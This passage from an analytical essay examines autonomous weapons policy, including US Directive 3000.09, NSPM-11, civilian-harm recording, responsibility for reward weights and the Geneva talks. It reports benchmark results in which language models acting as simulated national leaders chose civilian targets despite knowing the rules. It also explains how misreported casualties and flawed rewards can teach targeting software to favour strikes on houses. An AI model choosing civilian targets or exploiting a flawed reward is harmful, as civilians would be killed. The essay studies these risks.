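The United States never joined the Protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

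Before development, the officials verify that commanders will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. They check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its users intend and that, if it can't, it will stop or get further instructions. They also need test plans and a preliminary legal review. The weapon's design and intended use, including its "target selection and engagement logic", must account for risks to non-targets, which is the requirement most closely related to the objective.

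An official could use that phrase to demand the reward code, but the directive does not oblige anyone to do so. Two other provisions would support the demand. The technologies and data sources in the weapon must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", and testing must include an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms or intended targets later differ substantially from what the officials approved. Whether doubling the value of an infantryman would count as substantial is a matter of judgement.

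The directive aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which it does not quantify. Under the directive, minimising failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets."

Some weapons do not need the senior review. The directive does not cover mines, and it exempts supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects. It also exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets an operator has selected. Choosing a general class of targets does not count as selecting them, so a drone sent to find propane tanks, like the one that apparently struck Zaporizhzhia, would need the review. But the exemption depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, so a drone that can choose targets by itself does not need the review if the military does not intend to use that ability. *The Pentagon’s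 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) treats disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap in American policy.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Michael Horowitz, who presented the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system." Breaking Defense also inferred from an earlier official statement that either no proposed weapon had triggered the review or any that did had received a waiver, although later statements were more ambiguous. The department has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an official has ever asked what reward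 was used to train a weapon.

These rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the directive every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Yearly reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worries that updating them so quickly will weaken them, because the memorandum also aims to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter of 12 June, he asked what would prevent attacks on friendly forces and whether enemies might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into carrying out such attacks.

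Reviews also need staff. The directive takes some of its standards from the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) summarises a Government Accountability Office audit that found nearly half of that plan unfinished and the office overseeing AI 70 percent understaffed.

### Two tests of language models

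Researchers have begun to test language models for military roles before anyone relies on them. Two recent benchmarks test models as advisers or simulated decision-makers, not as weapon software, but their methods could apply to weapons too.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 act as national leaders in a simulated crisis. The models chose actions over many turns in 90 simulations set in three regions. Drinkall separately counted how often they chose civilian targets and "dual-use" targets, which serve both civilians and the military. He also gave strikes a simulated civilian casualty value, based on the American cut-off value.

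All three models chose civilian objects as targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The average casualty value of the models' strikes also rose during a crisis, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test with only one decision per model would have missed that increase.

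*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American documents on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the ethics rules for military staff. Language models from three families drafted the questions from extracts of those documents, and people checked them. In one question, an attack on a valuable target will probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if that harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions.

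Average scores ranged from 81.1 percent for Mistral 7B to 95.4 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Each sample question has only three options, so guessing would score about 33 percent. In two of the three sample questions, the wrong answers use absolute wording, such as "regardless of military advantage", while the correct one is qualified. A model could do well on such questions by using these differences in wording, without much legal knowledge. The third sample question is about an ethics official's duty to answer a request about a financial disclosure form, which has little to do with choosing targets.

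Johns and colleagues count a refusal to answer as a failure. That is reasonable for a legal question, since an adviser who won't discuss the rules of engagement is little use. But the same rule would be a bad way to score a weapon, because it would treat a stand-down as an error.

GPT-4o, which took both tests, shared the top score for knowledge of the rules but was also among the models that chose civilian targets. A high score on a knowledge test therefore doesn't rule out breaches in a test of target selection. Because the two benchmarks used different prompts and situations, comparing them can't establish how far GPT-4o's behaviour departed from its knowledge.

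One likely reason is that a legal question points out the issue to the model. The question about the 15 civilians states that civilians are present and asks what the law requires. In a crisis, the model is trying to protect its country and nobody has mentioned the law, so it has to recognize without prompting that a power station also supplies a hospital.

The gap could be wider in a system trained on a reward. Such a system may learn to recognise schools accurately, but if its reward is the same whether or not a target is beside a school, its training does not encourage it to use that knowledge. The system might even use the knowledge badly, for example by learning that vehicles parked near schools tend to stay still. An inspector should therefore put a school in the test scene without mentioning it and see whether the system's choice changes.

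### Harm that nobody records

Real attacks will produce surprises even after thorough testing, and developers can learn from them only if somebody records what happened. Analysts who assess battle damage look mainly at whether the target still works. Finding out whether a strike hurt civilians is a separate and often harder task. A drone's camera may show a burning lorry but not the family in the cellar next door. Investigators then depend on witnesses, hospitals, local reporters and visits to the site, which may be in enemy territory.

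Suppose an army has carried out 100 strikes on open roads and 100 on houses, and no strike killed more than one civilian. Deaths on a road are easy to see, while those in a collapsed house mostly go unrecorded. If developers retrain software on the records of these strikes, a strike that caused an unrecorded death counts as safe.

| Place | Strikes that killed a civilian | Deaths recorded | True rate | Recorded rate |
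|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 5 | 5 | 5% | 5% |
| House | 20 | 2 | 20% | 2% |

The records show fewer civilian deaths from strikes on houses than from strikes on roads, although strikes on houses actually killed four times as many civilians. Suppose the software earns an average of 0.8 points per strike for military effect and loses 10 points for each expected civilian death. Based on the records, a strike on a road is worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and a strike on a house is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Based on the actual deaths, a strike on a house is worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2.

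Raising the penalty to 20 would not correct this. A strike on a road would then score −0.2, so the software would stop attacking on roads, but a strike on a house would still appear to score 0.4, so it would go on attacking houses.

A better remedy is to investigate a random sample of strikes, whether or not anyone has complained. If a team examined 20 of the 100 strikes on houses and found four deaths, the best estimate for all 100 would be 20 deaths. Investigators should record deaths as "unknown" at sites they cannot reach, because someone might later read a blank as zero and reintroduce the error.

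Real counts can differ as much as the ones in this example. In April 2019, Amnesty International and Airwars concluded that the American-led coalition had killed more than 1,600 civilians during its 2017 campaign to capture Raqqa, Syria. The coalition had then acknowledged 159. Software trained only on the official figure would have started from about a tenth of the independent estimate, though independent investigators can make mistakes too.

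The United States set out a system for reducing and investigating civilian harm in a December 2023 instruction. In March 2025, American newspapers reported that the Pentagon planned to close the offices responsible for this work. The Department of War (a name the Department of Defense has also used since September 2025) was still using the instruction in June 2026, when its *Credible Information for Public Communications Regarding Casualty and Fatality Figures* (2026) cited it. In a letter that month, Gallego asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff of its own working on civilian harm.

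The June memorandum bars officials from publicly citing as authoritative any casualty figures from groups the United States designates as terrorist or from governments those groups control. This would cover the health ministry in Gaza, which Hamas runs. If officials lack credible information from a suitable source, they must say that they cannot provide an assessment, and they may not try to estimate the figures themselves.

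The Department of War is right that enemies may inflate casualty figures, and reporting "we don't know" is more honest than reporting zero. But strikes on houses often go unrecorded in places where the department has no information of its own. The memorandum does not stop analysts from using outside figures internally, and developers who retrain a weapon's software would need analysts to do so.

### Who answers for the weights

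Suppose a manufacturer trains a drone to fire when it is at least 91 percent confident that its target is a soldier. The defence ministry then doubles the value of an infantryman in the drone's objective, which lowers the threshold to 83 percent, and a commander sends the drone over a village. It attacks a man it rates as 85 percent likely to be a soldier, and he turns out to be a farmer. At the manufacturer's threshold, the drone would not have fired.

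The ministry's decision changed the outcome, but the commander has the legal duty to verify targets and take precautions. She can be blamed for using a drone whose threshold she knew was too low for a village. If nobody told her the threshold had changed, it would be unfair to hold her solely responsible. Directive 3000.09 requires those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. It names the officials who approve the weapon, but it does not require anyone to sign for the weights.

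*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a "legal attribution gap" for AI agents, including autonomous weapons. Software can prove that a system had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the action. The paper proposes a register that ties every system to an identified legal person, with machine-readable rules that the system checks each time it acts.

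The gap is smaller for states than this suggests, because Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. The ministry's government would therefore be responsible for the farmer's death if the attack was unlawful. Punishing an individual is much harder, because criminal law usually requires intent or at least recklessness, and an official who raised a value to get more attacks on infantry may have had neither.

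Blycha and colleagues also point out that in negligence law, a defendant needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. By that standard, someone who lowers a drone's firing threshold could not plead that the drone was unpredictable, because more attacks on the wrong people are the obvious result. Ordinary negligence law seldom applies to decisions made in battle, but a military could use the same standard when disciplining its own personnel.

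The manufacturer's position is changing, at least in the United States. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a new Pentagon policy that companies must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. When Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took what the association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against it in February and March 2026. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that NSPM-11 also bars companies from disabling models that the government has deployed.

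There is a good case that a government, not a company, should decide how its army fights. But if the government takes away a company's power to limit or withdraw a model, it also takes on more responsibility for how the model is used. The company should still answer for what it controlled, such as a training reward it wrote and did not disclose. A signed record of every change to the weights would make it much easier to divide the blame for the farmer's death.

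### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Its expert group finished its work in September 2026. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the group's final report did not reflect all the progress the experts had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

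At the review conference in November, governments failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. The ICRC responded by renewing its call for a treaty.

The talks have been mainly about human control and compliance with existing law. The experts have come closest to discussing objectives when discussing targets. Their 2023 report recommended that states, when necessary, limit the types of target a system can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Limiting target types affects the objective of a weapon that works from a target list. But the report did not address training rewards or the weights in a formula, so two drones with the same permitted targets could still require very different levels of confidence before firing.

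Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people, restrict the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, and rule out weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. If states read the last recommendation strictly, it could exclude a weapon with a learned policy if nobody can explain when the policy will fire.

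A treaty could also prohibit rewards that increase with the number of people killed, but this would be hard to enforce. Ukrainian investigators say they could read the list of recognisable targets in the wreckage of the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. The reward used to train a policy would not be in the wreckage, because a drone carries only the finished policy. Inspectors would need the training records, which a government could withhold or falsify, or would have to infer the reward from tests. A rule about target types is much easier to check, which is a strong practical reason to negotiate that rule first.

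### Are better objectives worth pursuing?

Human Rights Watch and the ICRC want binding rules that include prohibitions. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published just before the review conference, Human Rights Watch warned that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to rapidly advancing technology. Part of the case for prohibition is the moral belief that a machine should never decide to kill a person. Raising the machine's penalty for civilian deaths from 10 to 20 would not address that objection.

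People who favour developing the weapons reply that human soldiers are a low standard. Ronald Arkin, who built the ethical governor, has argued that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. Heller makes a related argument about tired and biased soldiers. Neither shows that existing weapons behave better than soldiers, and Arkin's governor relied on people being correctly identified. But their argument is a reason to build and test such systems, since civilians would benefit if the robots turned out to be more careful.

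Whether civilians would benefit overall also depends on how often armies attack. Suppose an army carries out ten strikes a month with crewed aircraft and kills four civilians in each, or 40 a month. It then buys a drone that kills only two per strike. If it still strikes ten times a month, the total falls to 20. But if its commanders trust the drone enough to strike 30 times, including in streets they used to avoid, the total rises to 60. A limit on civilian deaths for the whole operation would prevent that increase, whereas a better score for each strike would not.

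This is part of the broader charge that better objectives legitimize weapons that states ought to ban. A government that can point to an "ethical" drone may find it easier to resist a treaty, and its commanders may examine each strike less closely. Ben Daniel makes a similar argument about the bombing of Gaza. The charge can hold even if everyone involved is honest, because an engineer could reduce the harm from each attack and still make it easier for her government to start more.

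One reply is that the weapons are arriving anyway. People have already sent drones to destroy everything in a field near Bakhmut, without waiting for an ethical objective. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that some American military leaders think the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. This argument can be self-fulfilling, because each country's programme gives the next country a reason to start one. But it is hard to dispute as a description of the war in Ukraine, and the outcome in Geneva makes a binding treaty unlikely soon.

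Landmines offer a partial precedent. By the 1990s, manufacturers could make mines that destroyed or deactivated themselves after a set time, and the United States argued for keeping them. The 1997 treaty banned them along with the older kinds, so having a less harmful design did not prevent a ban. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and several European states, fearing Russia, began leaving the treaty in 2025. When armies outside the treaty lay mines, those that deactivate themselves are less dangerous to civilians.

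A ban of the kind the ICRC proposes would still leave many autonomous weapons in use, including missile defences and systems that attack tanks and warships. Those weapons need objectives, and a bad one could send a drone after a tank that its crew has abandoned beside a school, so work on objectives is useful even to people who want the ban. The charge of false legitimacy is more convincing when a government keeps the reward, the test scenes and the results secret, because outsiders then can't tell whether an objective described as careful actually counts kills. Letting independent inspectors choose the test scenes, including ones the manufacturer has never seen, would partly answer the charge.
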